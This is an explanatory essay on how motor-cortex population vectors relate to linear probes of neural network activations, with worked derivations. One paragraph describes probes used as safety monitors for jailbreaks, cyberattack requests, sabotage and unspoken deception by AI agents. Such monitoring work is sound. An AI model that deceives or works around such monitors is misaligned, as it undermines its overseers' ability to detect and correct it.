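# Population vectors and linear probes: what carries over from motor cortex to neural network activations, and what does not

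## Background: reading a variable from many units at once

A population vector is an estimate of the direction of a movement, computed from the firing of many neurons in motor cortex, the part of the brain's surface most closely tied to voluntary movement. The neurophysiologist Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues introduced it in the 1980s, working with monkeys that reached for targets. A linear probe is a formula that estimates some property of an input, such as whether a sentence is true or a request is malicious, from the numbers computed inside an artificial neural network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave the method its name. Both methods take a weighted sum over many units, where a unit is one neuron in a brain or one of the numbers in a network. Some researchers who study the insides of neural networks now cite population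 vectors as a precursor of linear probes. How much this precedent supports the use of probes depends on which assumptions behind population vectors also hold in a network.

### From one unit to many

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is its number of spikes per second. To relate that rate to movement, an experimenter has an animal reach in several directions, many times each, and averages the rate for each direction. Average activity plotted against the variable of interest is the neuron's tuning curve. Many neurons in motor cortex have broad tuning curves, close to a cosine:

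f(θ) = b + k cos(θ − θ₀)

Here θ is the movement direction, b is the baseline rate, k is the tuning strength, and θ₀ is the preferred direction, for which the neuron fires most.

The firing rate of one such neuron leaves the movement direction ambiguous. If b is 20 spikes per second, k is 10, and the preferred direction is straight to the right (0°), a rate of 25 fits movements at +60° and −60° equally well. A second neuron with the same b and k that prefers 90° fires at about 29 for the first movement and 11 for the second, so the two rates together identify the direction.

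Noise is the other problem, since a neuron's rate varies even between identical reaches. A cosine is flat at its peak, so our first neuron's rate falls by only 0.15 spikes per second when the movement turns 10° away from its preferred direction, which is too little to detect in a single reach. On the steep part of the curve, the same 10° turn changes the rate by about 1.7 spikes per second. When many neurons have scattered preferred directions, some are always on the steep part of their curves, and averaging across neurons removes much of the noise. The population vector combines the neurons by adding up their preferred directions, each weighted by that neuron's change in firing from baseline.

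Activations in an artificial network are the counterpart of firing rates in the brain. The network is made of layers of units, with each layer feeding the next, and a unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. All the activations at one layer form a vector, h. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector. Each layer reads that vector, computes an update r and adds it, so that h becomes h + r. This running vector is called the residual stream. Much of the updating brings in context. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* that the word "game" ends up with different vectors in a text about sports and a text about poaching.

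Single units in a language model are ambiguous too, but for a different reason. A motor cortex neuron can respond identically to two values of one variable, whereas a language model unit often responds to several unrelated things, which interpretability researchers call polysemanticity. For example, unit A might output 1 for French text plus 1 for text about cooking, for a total of 2 on a French recipe, while unit B outputs 1 for text about cooking, whatever the language. An output of 1 from unit A could then mean a French novel or an English recipe. Subtracting B's output from A's gives 1 for French text and 0 for other text, even though B alone carries no information about whether the text is French.

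### What a linear probe is

A linear probe computes

y = w·h + c

where w holds one weight per unit, w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and c is a constant. The researcher runs labelled examples through the network, records h for each, and picks w and c so that y predicts the label. The network itself does not change.

The simplest choice of w is the mean difference, which is the average activation over examples that have the concept minus the average over examples that lack it. Each unit's weight then depends only on that unit's activations. Logistic regression converts y into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−y)), and adjusts all the weights together to maximise the probability of the correct labels. For a continuous quantity, such as a date, ridge regression also fits the weights together, but it minimises the squared error of y plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty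 makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

These methods can disagree. If French and cooking occur independently in the examples, the mean difference gives unit A a weight of 1 and unit B a weight of 0, and the probe cannot distinguish the French novel from the English recipe. Least squares gives them weights of 1 and −1, and its probe makes no errors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that logistic regression optimises classification over all the training activations, so it can separate the classes better when their means are not the best guide.

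Even when a probe separates two classes well, its weights don't necessarily show what matters to the outcome. *Probes*, a set of 2026 lecture slides from CS 221M, gives the example of a professor who wants more students to pass the final. Students who pass have higher grades on average and have handed in more assignments, and the two are correlated. Logistic regression can still give grades a positive weight and assignments a negative one. Those weights may predict passing well enough, but raising grades and discouraging homework makes no sense as advice to the professor. The mean difference is positive on both, so it at least describes what passing students look like.

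Alain and Bengio used a multiclass version, softmax(Wh + b), which gives one probability per class. They fitted a separate probe at each layer of image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 94% after the first residual block and 31% after the sixteenth. A layer cannot add information about the image that the layer before it lacked, but it can put that information in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

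They also found that in a small network for handwritten digits, before any training, probes on the random early layers already cut the error from 8% to 2%. Randomly mixing the inputs and then applying a simple nonlinearity was enough to produce this improvement, so a good probe score does not by itself show that the network learned to represent anything.

As of 2026, researchers use probes to find out what information is present at a given layer, and sometimes reuse the probe weights to steer the model's behaviour. They also study why such a simple readout works in a deep nonlinear network. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) calls most earlier results descriptive and looks for an explanation in the architecture.

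Probes are also used for monitoring, where they add almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work at Google DeepMind that led to the use of probes to detect cyberattack requests in the public version of Gemini. Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes did about as well at catching jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, flag conversations that might lead to serious harm. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) deals with malicious inputs to AI agents, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) deals with sabotage and unspoken deception. Not all of these monitors are strictly linear. A long prompt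 has thousands of token vectors, and Kramár and colleagues found that averaging a linear score over all of them worked less well than designs that pick out the most suspicious stretch.

### Who has drawn the comparison

The argument from precedent is that a weighted sum should work on a language model because it works on motor cortex. Motor cortex spreads information about a reach over many broadly tuned neurons, and a weighted sum recovers it. A language model also spreads information about a text over many units that make little sense one at a time. The method's record in the brain is therefore taken as a reason to trust it in the network. This could mean only that a distributed code doesn't prevent a linear readout, or, more ambitiously, that the system actually uses the variable the readout recovers.

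Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, describe a shift towards treating the population, rather than the neuron, as the basic unit of computation. They name Georgopoulos's population vectors as a forerunner, along with the cell assemblies that Donald Hebb proposed in the 1940s. One of their central concepts is the coding dimension. In a space with one axis per neuron, this is a direction along which activity changes with some piece of task information. To find it, researchers fit a model that predicts the information from the recorded activity, then project the activity onto the model's axis. When the model is linear, it is a linear probe. Ebitz and Hayden add that neurons with no tuning of their own can contribute to a coding dimension, as unit B did above. *The Spatiotemporal Organization of Motor Cortex Activity Supporting Manual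 Dexterity* (2025) likewise credits Georgopoulos with turning attention from single units to populations and shaping later work on brain-computer interfaces.

The link is less developed in interpretability research. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) recover relations such as family ties from a language model's activations. When they note that linear probing of language models has been widely explored, they cite Humphrey, Schmidt and Thompson (1970) and Georgopoulos's 1986 paper ahead of Alain and Bengio. Neither of the two older papers is about language models, and the sentence that cites them gives no argument for the connection. The forum post *Towards a Unified Interpretability of Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* also mentions the population vector, in a short history of neuroscience presented beside a short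 history of interpretability.

In the account of Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, neuroscience moved from selective single neurons to population codes, for which they cite Georgopoulos, and then to the dynamics of whole populations. Interpretability, they say, has been repeating much of that path. They present this history as a warning. A variable can be decoded from a system that doesn't use it, and neuroscientists took decades to learn to treat decodability and use as separate claims.

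Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, apply the same geometrical measures to brains and artificial networks, including how easily a flat boundary can separate two categories. Nastase and colleagues go further and describe a language model's vectors as a neural population code with the same general format as the brain's. They limit the claim to format because the two systems differ in circuitry, learning rule and training data. They also caution that a construct someone can decode from a model does not necessarily drive its computations.

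The lineage from population vectors to linear probes rests mostly on citations and passing mentions. Few writers argue in detail that the population vector's success should raise confidence in linear probes, and those who take the parallel most seriously also warn against drawing ambitious conclusions from it.

### Three meanings of "independent"

Much of the comparison depends on assumptions of independence. "Independence" can mean three different conditions, and a population of units can meet any one of them without meeting the other two.

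A population vector points in the correct direction only if strongly tuned neurons do not cluster around particular preferred directions. For example, if four equally strongly tuned neurons prefer right, up, left and down, their weighted preferred directions for a reach up and to the right at 45° add up to exactly 45°. If the tuning strength of the neuron that prefers right is doubled, the sum shifts to about 34°, although every neuron still responds regularly. A fitted decoder can correct for this by giving the strong neuron a smaller weight.

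Noise is independent across units if, with the decoded variable held fixed, one unit's random variation gives no information about another's. In that case, averaging 100 equally noisy neurons cuts the noise to a tenth. If the neurons drift up and down together, averaging doesn't reduce the shared part, however many neurons the experimenter records. In a network, the same text produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding, so "noise" refers to the effects of everything else that differs between texts. For someone probing for French, the responses of units A and B to cooking are noise that the two units share.

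The remaining sense of independence is the ordinary one, applied to features, the properties of the input that a network keeps track of. Two features are independent in this sense if either can change without the other. For example, a text can switch from English to French whether it is about a man or a woman. Reading one feature does not pick up the other if their directions in activation space are at right angles, but Bau (2024) observes in the course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that the directions of independent features often are not. Bau gives two explanations. Elhage and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network packs in more features than it has units. Park, Choe and Veitch argue that the usual way of measuring angles is wrong, and that features that can change separately do have perpendicular directions after a correction for how the model's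 output vectors vary together. Bau suspects gaps in the assumptions behind their proofs.

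## Recordings: how the population vector was built and how well it worked

The population vector grew out of a simpler question about whether single neurons in motor cortex have preferred directions. Earlier experimenters had mostly used two opposite movements, such as pushing and pulling, which are too few to draw a tuning curve. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982) used movements in eight directions in *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements*.

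### Eight directions on a flat surface

Four rhesus monkeys learned to slide a lightweight handle across a board with one lamp at its centre and eight more in a circle 8 cm from it. A monkey held the handle over the central lamp for one to three seconds until an outer lamp came on, then moved the handle to that lamp for a drink. Meanwhile, a microelectrode in the arm area of motor cortex recorded the spikes of a single neuron. The researchers found 606 neurons that fired with movements of the shoulder or elbow, and 323 of these were active in the task.

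For each active neuron they averaged the firing rate in each direction, from the moment the lamp came on to the end of the movement, and fitted

D = b₀ + b₁ sin θ + b₂ cos θ

by least squares. This is the cosine tuning curve in a form that linear regression can handle. One neuron gave D = 32.37 + 7.281 sin θ − 21.343 cos θ, which is the same as a baseline of 32.37 spikes per second, a tuning strength of 22.55 and a preferred direction of 161°, or leftward and slightly away from the body. The curve accounted for about 95% of the variation among that neuron's eight averages.

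Of the 323 neurons, 241 had a preferred direction. The cosine fitted about three quarters of those well, explaining at least 70% of the variation, and the rest had narrower curves. Only one neuron fired for just one direction, which made it unlikely that each movement has dedicated neurons. In their 1982 paper, Georgopoulos and colleagues suggested that neurons with overlapping tuning curves cooperate, but left open how.

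In this sample, 20.7% of the neurons preferred 45° (away from the body and to the right) and only 6.2% preferred the opposite direction, whereas an even spread would put 12.5% at each of the eight directions. The researchers found the same imbalance in all five hemispheres they recorded from. One explanation they offered is that gravity helped with movements back towards the body, since the board sloped towards the monkey.

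### The vote and the sum

In *Cortical Populations and Behaviour*, Amirikian and Georgopoulos date the rule for combining neurons to 1983, when the group applied it to movements on a flat surface. By 1986 they had extended it to reaches in three dimensions. A monkey faced a central button at shoulder level, surrounded by eight target buttons, each 12.5 cm from the centre. When the central light went off and a target lit up, the monkey reached out and pushed it.

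The researchers studied 282 neurons in the first monkey. They dropped 41 whose firing did not differ reliably between directions, and another 17 whose firing did differ but did not fit the tuning equation. That left 224. The equation was

d(M) = b + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + b₃m₃

where M is an arrow of length one in the direction of the movement, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are its components along three axes. The regression gives four numbers per neuron. The tuning strength k is the length of the vector (b₁, b₂, b₃), and dividing that vector by k gives the preferred direction C, which also has length one. The equation then becomes

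d(M) = b + k cos θ

where θ is now the angle between the movement and the preferred direction.

For the example neuron in the 1986 report, the fitted equation was d(M) = 17.37 + 6.99m₁ + 8.83m₂ − 13.07m₃. This gives a tuning strength of 17.25 and a preferred direction of (0.41, 0.51, −0.76). One of the eight movements was in the direction (0.23, 0.78, −0.58), about 21° from the preferred direction, and the equation predicts about 33.5 spikes per second for it.

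Each neuron's vote is (d − b)C, its change in firing from baseline multiplied by its preferred direction. Here the change is about 16.1, so the vote is roughly (6.5, 8.2, −12.2). For a reach in exactly the opposite direction, the predicted rate drops to about 1.3 spikes per second and the change becomes −16.1. The vote then points away from the neuron's preferred direction, so a neuron that nearly stops firing counts as much as one that fires hard. The population vector is the sum over all the neurons:

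P(M) = Σ (dᵢ(M) − bᵢ)Cᵢ

The example neuron's contribution can only point along its own axis, so it missed the movement direction by 21°. The sum over all 224 neurons missed it by 8.3°. Across the eight directions, the sum's error averaged 15.8° and ranged from 7.2° to 21.9°. With only 12 usable neurons from a second monkey, the average error was 30.4°. Random sets of 12 neurons from the first monkey gave a similar error of 29.7°, so the small sample probably explains the difference.

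### The 1988 figures

The fullest account came in two 1988 papers, both titled *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*. In the first, Schwartz, Kettner and Georgopoulos described 568 single neurons from two monkeys, 475 of which fitted the tuning equation. In the second, Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz combined those 475 into population vectors, which differed from the direction of movement by an average of 14.6°.

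To calculate that headline figure, Georgopoulos and colleagues put each movement direction into each neuron's fitted tuning equation and used the resulting firing rate. They did this because the equation also gives rates for untested directions. When they used the measured rates instead, averaged over repeated reaches, the error was 16.1°.

They tried twelve ways of weighting the votes, with these average errors:

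| Weight given to each vote | Measured rates | Predicted rates |
|---|---|---|
| rate | 34.1° | 34.9° |
| rate − baseline | 16.1° | 14.6° |
| rate ÷ tuning strength | 29.4° | 29.9° |
| (rate − baseline) ÷ tuning strength | 13.5° | 9.8° |
| rate ÷ baseline | 17.0° | 16.0° |
| (rate − baseline) ÷ baseline | 13.1° | 11.8° |

For the measured rates, "baseline" is the neuron's average rate over all eight directions, and "tuning strength" is half the difference between its highest and lowest average rates. The choice of weights matters much more than the choice between measured and predicted rates. The paper called the code robust because all twelve versions correlated significantly with the movement, but an error of 35° is large, about half the angle between neighbouring targets.

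They ran simulations to estimate how much the vector would vary by chance. In each one, they drew 475 neurons at random from the original 475, allowing repeats, and drew each neuron's firing rate at random from a distribution with that neuron's average and variation between reaches. They did this 100 times for each movement. The cone around the average vector that contained 95 of the 100 results had a half-angle of 10.6°, averaged over the eight movements. The half-angle was 6.2° when they varied only the choice of neurons and 8.4° when they varied only the firing rates.

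They then repeated the simulation with populations of 10 to 475 neurons. The cone narrowed quickly at first but changed little beyond about 150 neurons, and it was 11.2° at 475 neurons in this run. According to Amirikian and Georgopoulos, a reliable estimate needs 100 to 150 neurons, or far fewer with optimised methods such as the optimal linear estimator.

The cone describes scatter around the population vector's average direction, which may differ from the direction of movement. The average error of 14.6° is larger than the cone, so much of it must be systematic. The 14.6° calculation takes every firing rate from an equation, so it includes no random variation in firing. Adding neurons with the same mix of preferred directions and tuning strengths would not remove that error.

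### When the sum is exact

An appendix to the 1988 paper proves that the population vector points exactly along the movement, in a large enough population, under three conditions:

- Each neuron's tuning is radially symmetric, meaning that its response depends only on the angle between the movement and its preferred direction, and is stronger on average for movements towards that direction than away from it.
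- Coverage is even.
- The tuning parameters, b and k, are independent of preferred direction.

The proof starts with one neuron, whose preferred direction is C. Each possible movement is represented by an arrow in the direction of the movement, with a length equal to the neuron's weight for it. Because the tuning is symmetric around C, the sideways parts of the arrows cancel and their sum lies along C. The weight depends only on the angle between the movement and the preferred direction, so the same argument works if the movement M is fixed and the preferred direction varies. The arrows then point in the preferred directions, and their sum lies along M. Because the population covers the preferred directions evenly, its votes add up to this second sum. If b and k differ between neurons, the argument applies separately to each group of neurons with the same values, since the third condition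 ensures that each group has even coverage.

Cosine tuning is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding*, report that later work found tuning curves narrower than a cosine, which the proof allows. They also report that 16% of cases had two peaks, which violates the symmetry condition.

Georgopoulos and colleagues argued that the vector was accurate because their neurons came close to meeting all three conditions, not because of the number of neurons. The evidence was fairly thin. For the third condition, they relied on plots in which large and small values of b and k appeared across the range of preferred directions. For even coverage, Schwartz and colleagues used the Rayleigh test, which did not reject uniformity. That test mainly detects a surplus of preferred directions on one side, and it can miss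 a surplus at both ends of an axis, which would still bias the population vector towards that axis. Schwartz and colleagues noticed somewhat more preferred directions near the horizontal, but could not tell whether this came from their sampling.

The table of errors gives a better idea of how far the neurons departed from the three conditions, since all twelve weightings would have zero error if the conditions held perfectly. When the weight is the raw firing rate, each neuron adds its baseline times its preferred direction whatever the movement is. These constant contributions cancel only if they are balanced across directions. They evidently were not, because subtracting the baseline cut the error from 34.9° to 14.6°. Dividing by the baseline instead, which makes every neuron's constant contribution the same size, cut it to 16.0°. This suggests that the imbalance came from the neurons with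 high baselines.

Dividing the baseline-corrected vote by tuning strength stopped strongly tuned neurons from dominating, which reduced the error further, to 9.8°. Some of the remaining error probably reflects uneven coverage. Some may also come from replacing impossible negative firing rates with zero. The researchers had to do this for 127 of the 475 neurons, because the equation predicted negative rates for movements opposite to the preferred direction.

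### Direction before the movement starts

Georgopoulos and colleagues also computed the population vector every 20 milliseconds, this time from measured rates. Each neuron's weight was its average rate in that bin minus its average rate in the half second before the target lit up. In the example they show, the vector pointed in the direction of the reach 160 milliseconds before the arm moved, so feedback from the moving arm could not have produced that signal.

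They joined successive population vectors tip to tail to draw a "neural" trajectory, which resembled the path the wrist was about to take. They judged the match by eye because they knew of no statistical method for comparing two such paths.

The 1986 report had already proposed using the population vector "as a probe" to follow how a population of neurons processes direction over time. Alain and Bengio did something similar with linear classifiers, but they sampled successive layers of a network rather than one brain area at successive moments. In one early application of the population vector, monkeys had to wait between half a second and about three seconds before reaching, and the vector pointed towards the coming movement during the wait.

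Amirikian and Georgopoulos describe a later memory experiment with 171 neurons. A target light came on for 300 milliseconds, and the monkey then had to remember its position for another 450 to 750 milliseconds before moving. The vector kept pointing close to the remembered target and was longer than in a version of the task where the light stayed on. They interpret the extra length as a memory signal, since a purely visual response should have been stronger with the light still visible. The movement that follows provides a check on the vector's direction but not on what its length means.

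### What the design leaves out

Schwartz and colleagues pooled the 475 neurons from separate recordings, usually making one electrode penetration a day for about 30 days in each of four hemispheres. The pooled data therefore contain no information about noise correlations. The simulated cones don't provide it either, because the simulation drew each neuron's random firing separately, which assumes independent noise. Georgopoulos and colleagues thought simultaneous recordings would give similar, and probably more accurate, results, but they could not test this. A linear probe does not have this problem, because all the activations in a layer come from the same input and the training data include any variation the units share.

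The researchers also built the vector from a selected population. They chose neurons related to arm movements, then dropped 62 that showed no reliable difference between directions and 31 that differed in an irregular way. This selection makes sense because the method needs a preferred direction for every neuron. A linear probe, by contrast, normally uses every unit in a layer and can benefit from units with no tuning of their own, as Ebitz and Hayden noted and the French and cooking example showed.

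Another weakness is that the researchers fitted the preferred directions and tested the vector on the same eight movements, whereas someone training a probe would normally hold back some examples for testing. The 1986 report mentions a preliminary check with 88 neurons, in which the vector predicted eight new movements from new starting points, but it gives no error figure. The researchers also could not compare the vector with the arm's actual path on each trial, because they tracked the arm in separate sessions.

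A small error shows that direction can be read out from motor cortex, but it doesn't show that motor cortex represents direction rather than, say, muscle activity. *A Look Back* (Lindsay, 2021) reports that later studies also read out arm speed, force, position and muscle activity from the same area.

### Later views

Georgopoulos and Carpenter (2015) continue to defend the population vector in *Coding of movements in the motor cortex*. They call the control of artificial arms an "acid test" for theories of how motor cortex codes movement, and count the population vector's success there as evidence that both it and directional tuning are useful. They acknowledge that it is not the most accurate decoder. For movements of single fingers, it came within 30° of the actual direction, and the optimal linear estimator within 16°. They respond that the estimator adjusts its weights to minimise the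 error and so gives the best possible outcome, while the population vector "reflects the reality of the experiment".

The population vector's weights come from each neuron's own tuning and not from a search for the best answer, but that doesn't make the vector a more faithful account of what the brain does with those neurons. The 1988 table shows that the result depends heavily on which weighting the researcher picks, and nothing in the recordings identifies one of them as the brain's own.

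In the leech, there is evidence that the animal's own circuit computes something like a population vector, which the recordings from monkey motor cortex could not provide. A leech bends away from touch, and Tsytsarev and colleagues describe experiments on the four pressure-sensitive neurons in each body segment that drive this reflex. These neurons have tuning curves close to a cosine, and their preferred locations are evenly spaced around the body. When researchers stimulated two of them at once, the leech's response matched the vector sum. The strength of the connections to the next layer of neurons also followed the cosine rule.

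Tsytsarev and colleagues treat vector summation as a general principle of sensing and movement, and extend it to colour vision and smell. Evidence from the leech supports that idea much better than a successful readout does, because a researcher can compute a vector sum from any set of tuned neurons, whether or not the animal uses it.

The tuning equation is still used, even in decoders that no longer compute a population vector. *Association profile conditioning in a set-temporal transformer for cross-session intracortical motor decoding* (2026) fits the same baseline, sine and cosine terms to each recorded unit, then passes the coefficients to a transformer that does the decoding.

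## Derivation: the population vector as a special case of a linear probe

The tuning equation, written for all the neurons at once, has the same form as an assumption that interpretability researchers make about language models. This lets us state exactly when a population vector and a fitted probe agree.

### One equation for the whole population

For a reach on a flat surface, the movement direction M has two components, m₁ (to the right) and m₂ (upwards). The tuning equation for neuron i is then

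rᵢ = bᵢ + kᵢ(Cᵢ·M)

because the dot product of two arrows of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. Now list the rates of all N neurons in a vector r and their baselines in a vector b, and stack the scaled arrows kᵢCᵢ as the rows of a matrix B, which has N rows and two columns. The N equations become one:

r = b + BM

Each row of B belongs to a neuron. It is an arrow in movement space, the neuron's preferred direction multiplied by its tuning strength. Each column belongs to a component of the movement and holds one number per neuron, so it is a vector in activation space. If the columns are β₁ and β₂, the same equation reads

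r = b + m₁β₁ + m₂β₂

A movement to the right adds the fixed pattern β₁ to the baseline activity, and a movement partly to the right adds a fraction of that pattern.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network likewise stores a feature's value as a multiple of a fixed vector. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write this as f = Az, where f is a layer's activations, z lists the values of all the text's features, and each column of A is the vector for one feature. Apart from the baseline, this is the tuning equation with A in place of B and z in place of M. Interpretability researchers would call the columns of B concept directions.

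Researchers do not fully agree on what the linear representation hypothesis requires. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two ideas that an earlier definition had combined. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, so their vectors add when they occur together and a more intense feature has a longer vector. Olah considers the second idea much deeper. Reach direction is not one-dimensional, since it needs two columns, and the activity r traces an ellipse as M goes around the circle. Language models have similar features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the days of the week, which lie on a circle, as a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a single direction. By that standard, reach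 direction in motor cortex is also a counterexample.

Whether a code counts as linear also depends on which variable the probe predicts. A linear probe for the angle θ would do badly, because movements at 1° and 359° are almost identical but have very different labels. Probes for m₁ = cos θ and m₂ = sin θ avoid this problem. Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black pieces from white ones, but reached 99% when distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

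Scaling means different things in the two equations. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a longer vector represents a stronger feature. But m₁ is a cosine, so doubling it gives a different direction, or no direction if the result is above one. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls such features "value-coding" and suggests they may be an exception to strict linearity.

In motor cortex, the length could stand for speed. Inoue, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Decoding arm speed during reaching*, replace M with the velocity v, so a faster movement in the same direction produces more of the same pattern. They found that they also needed a term for speed alone:

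rᵢ = bᵢ + kᵢ(Cᵢ·v) + sᵢ|v|

They compared the two terms using the ratio s/(k + |s|), which is 0.5 when s and k are equal. Its median was 0.57 in one monkey and 0.41 in the other, so the speed term was about as large as the directional one. Because |v| is not a linear function of v, the activity of these neurons was not linear in velocity alone.

### Undoing the equation

If each neuron's arrow in the population vector also keeps its tuning strength, the sum of the votes is

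P = Σ (rᵢ − bᵢ)kᵢCᵢ = B′(r − b)

where B′ is B with its rows and columns swapped. The first component of P is β₁·(r − b) and the second is β₂·(r − b). Each is a weighted sum of activity plus a constant, which is the definition of a linear probe. A population vector is therefore two linear probes side by side, or three for reaches in space.

To see when P points the right way, ignore noise and substitute BM for r − b:

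P = B′BM

B′B has two rows and two columns however many neurons there are. P points along M for every movement only if B′B is a positive multiple of the identity matrix, which changes the length of an arrow and leaves its direction alone. Any other B′B stretches movement space more along one axis than another and pulls most estimates towards the longer axis. Multiplying by the inverse removes the distortion:

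M̂ = (B′B)⁻¹B′(r − b)

This is the optimal linear estimator, which *Comparison of brain–computer interface decoding algorithms in open-loop and closed-loop control* (Koyama, Chase and colleagues, 2009) credits to Emilio Salinas and Larry Abbott (1994). It is the ordinary least-squares solution, the M̂ for which BM̂ is closest to the observed change in activity. The inverse exists as long as the columns of B are linearly independent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls this property decomposability when it holds for a network's features.

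If every neuron has a tuning strength of one, the diagonal entries of B′B are the sums of cos² and sin² over the preferred directions, which add up to N. Even coverage makes these entries equal and the off-diagonal entries zero, so B′B is N/2 times the identity and the estimator reduces to (2/N)B′(r − b). Koyama and colleagues give the general factor as the number of movement dimensions divided by N. With even coverage, therefore, the population vector and the optimal linear estimator differ only by a constant factor.

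The condition is that (B′B)⁻¹ be diagonal with equal diagonal entries. *Bias, optimal linear estimation* (Chase, Schwartz and Kass, 2009) omits the requirement that the entries be equal. If two neurons prefer right and one prefers up, B′B is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, but the population vector for a movement at 45° points to about 27°.

In another respect, the condition is easier to meet than a uniform spread. A preferred direction and its opposite contribute equally to B′B, so for cosine tuning only the balance between axes matters. The Rayleigh test used in 1988 could miss an imbalance between axes.

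A population vector can decode direction from just a few well-placed neurons. Dayan and Abbott, in *Theoretical Neuroscience*, describe four neurons that a cricket uses to sense the direction of air currents. Their preferred directions are 90° apart, and their tuning curves are cosines with the negative half set to zero. In simulations that matched the neurons' recorded variability, the population vector had a typical error of about 6°. The cricket needs four neurons for two axes only because firing rates cannot be negative. Activations in a transformer's residual stream can be negative, so one unit could cover both ends of an axis.

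### Two neurons, 45° apart

Chase and colleagues illustrate the bias with two cosine-tuned neurons, one preferring 0° and the other 45°. If both have a tuning strength of one, the rows of B are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71).

A movement at 90° is perpendicular to the first neuron's preferred direction, so that neuron stays at baseline and contributes nothing. The second neuron's rate rises by 0.71. Its arrow is the only one in the sum, so the population vector is (0.5, 0.5), which points to 45° instead of 90°. Averaging over repeated movements would not correct this error, because it does not come from noise.

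For these two neurons,

| B′B | | | (B′B)⁻¹ | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | | −1 | 3 |

Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by the inverse gives (0, 1), an arrow of length one at 90°. The correction gives each neuron a new arrow. The neuron that prefers 0° contributes along (1, −1), which is −45°, and the neuron that prefers 45° contributes along (0, 1.41), which is 90°. Each new arrow is perpendicular to the other neuron's preferred direction, which stops one neuron's signal from leaking into the other's.

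The bias also affects the population vector's length. The vector points in the correct direction for movements at 22.5°, halfway between the two preferred directions, and at 112.5°, but it is almost six times as long for the first. In a brain-computer interface that uses this length to set cursor speed, the cursor would move much faster along one axis than the other.

Correcting the bias makes the estimate noisier in some directions. If each neuron has independent noise with variance σ², the corrected estimate of m₂ has variance 3σ², compared with σ² for two neurons whose preferred directions are 90° apart. Neither neuron in the example has a preferred direction close to upward, so the decoder has to amplify a weak signal, which also amplifies the noise.

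Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues (1998), in *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction*, imagine a motor system with only two neurons, similar to the pair above. Each neuron drives the limb in a fixed direction, and the movement is the vector sum of the two drives. Both neurons would show perfect cosine tuning, but each neuron's preferred direction would differ from the direction in which it drives the limb, unless the two driving directions were at right angles. If the preferred directions were 0° and 45°, the driving directions would be −45° and 90°, the same arrows as in the corrected decoder. A preferred direction describes how a neuron's activity varies with movement, but the neuron's effect on the movement also depends on the other neurons.

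### Even coverage in a network

The entries of B′B also describe the columns of B. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of β₁ and β₂, and both off-diagonal entries are β₁·β₂. B′B is therefore a multiple of the identity exactly when the columns are orthogonal and equally long. This means that the neurons cover movement space evenly exactly when the concept directions in activation space are orthogonal and equally long, in which case r traces a circle rather than an ellipse.

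The earlier example of French texts and cooking shows what happens in a network without it. The concept directions are (1, 0) for French and (1, 1) for cooking, which are 45° apart. B′ gives French the mean-difference weights, which failed to distinguish an English recipe from a French novel. (B′B)⁻¹B′ gives it the least-squares weights, which distinguished them. The inverse corrects for concept directions that are close together, as it did for the preferred directions of the two neurons.

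Most users of probes need only half of the condition, which is that the concept directions be orthogonal. Unequal column lengths distort the result when a researcher turns m₁ and m₂ into an angle, because both must be on the same scale. They do no harm with a probe for French and a probe for cooking, because each has its own threshold and nobody combines their outputs into an angle.

Two random directions in a large network are usually nearly orthogonal. In a space of N units, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√N in magnitude, or 0.016 for 4,096 units. Near-orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that a network has organised its concepts in any particular way. According to Lee and colleagues, later work weakened Park, Choe and Veitch's claim about perpendicular directions by showing that random concepts are also nearly orthogonal, and that a correction like the one Park, Choe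 and Veitch used can itself produce near-orthogonality.

Small overlaps also add up. If 100 other features are active at equal strength along random directions, their combined interference with a mean-difference probe on 4,096 units is typically about 16% of the signal. Related concepts, such as French and Spanish, may overlap far more than random directions do.

The larger difference from motor cortex is the shape of B. In motor cortex, hundreds of neurons encode two or three movement components, so B is tall and thin. Dayan and Abbott note that three neurons with full cosine tuning could in principle encode every direction in space, so a population of thousands is highly redundant. Under superposition, a network has more features than units, so B is wider than it is tall. Its columns can't all be orthogonal, or even linearly independent, so B′B has no inverse and the optimal linear estimator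 for all the features at once does not exist.

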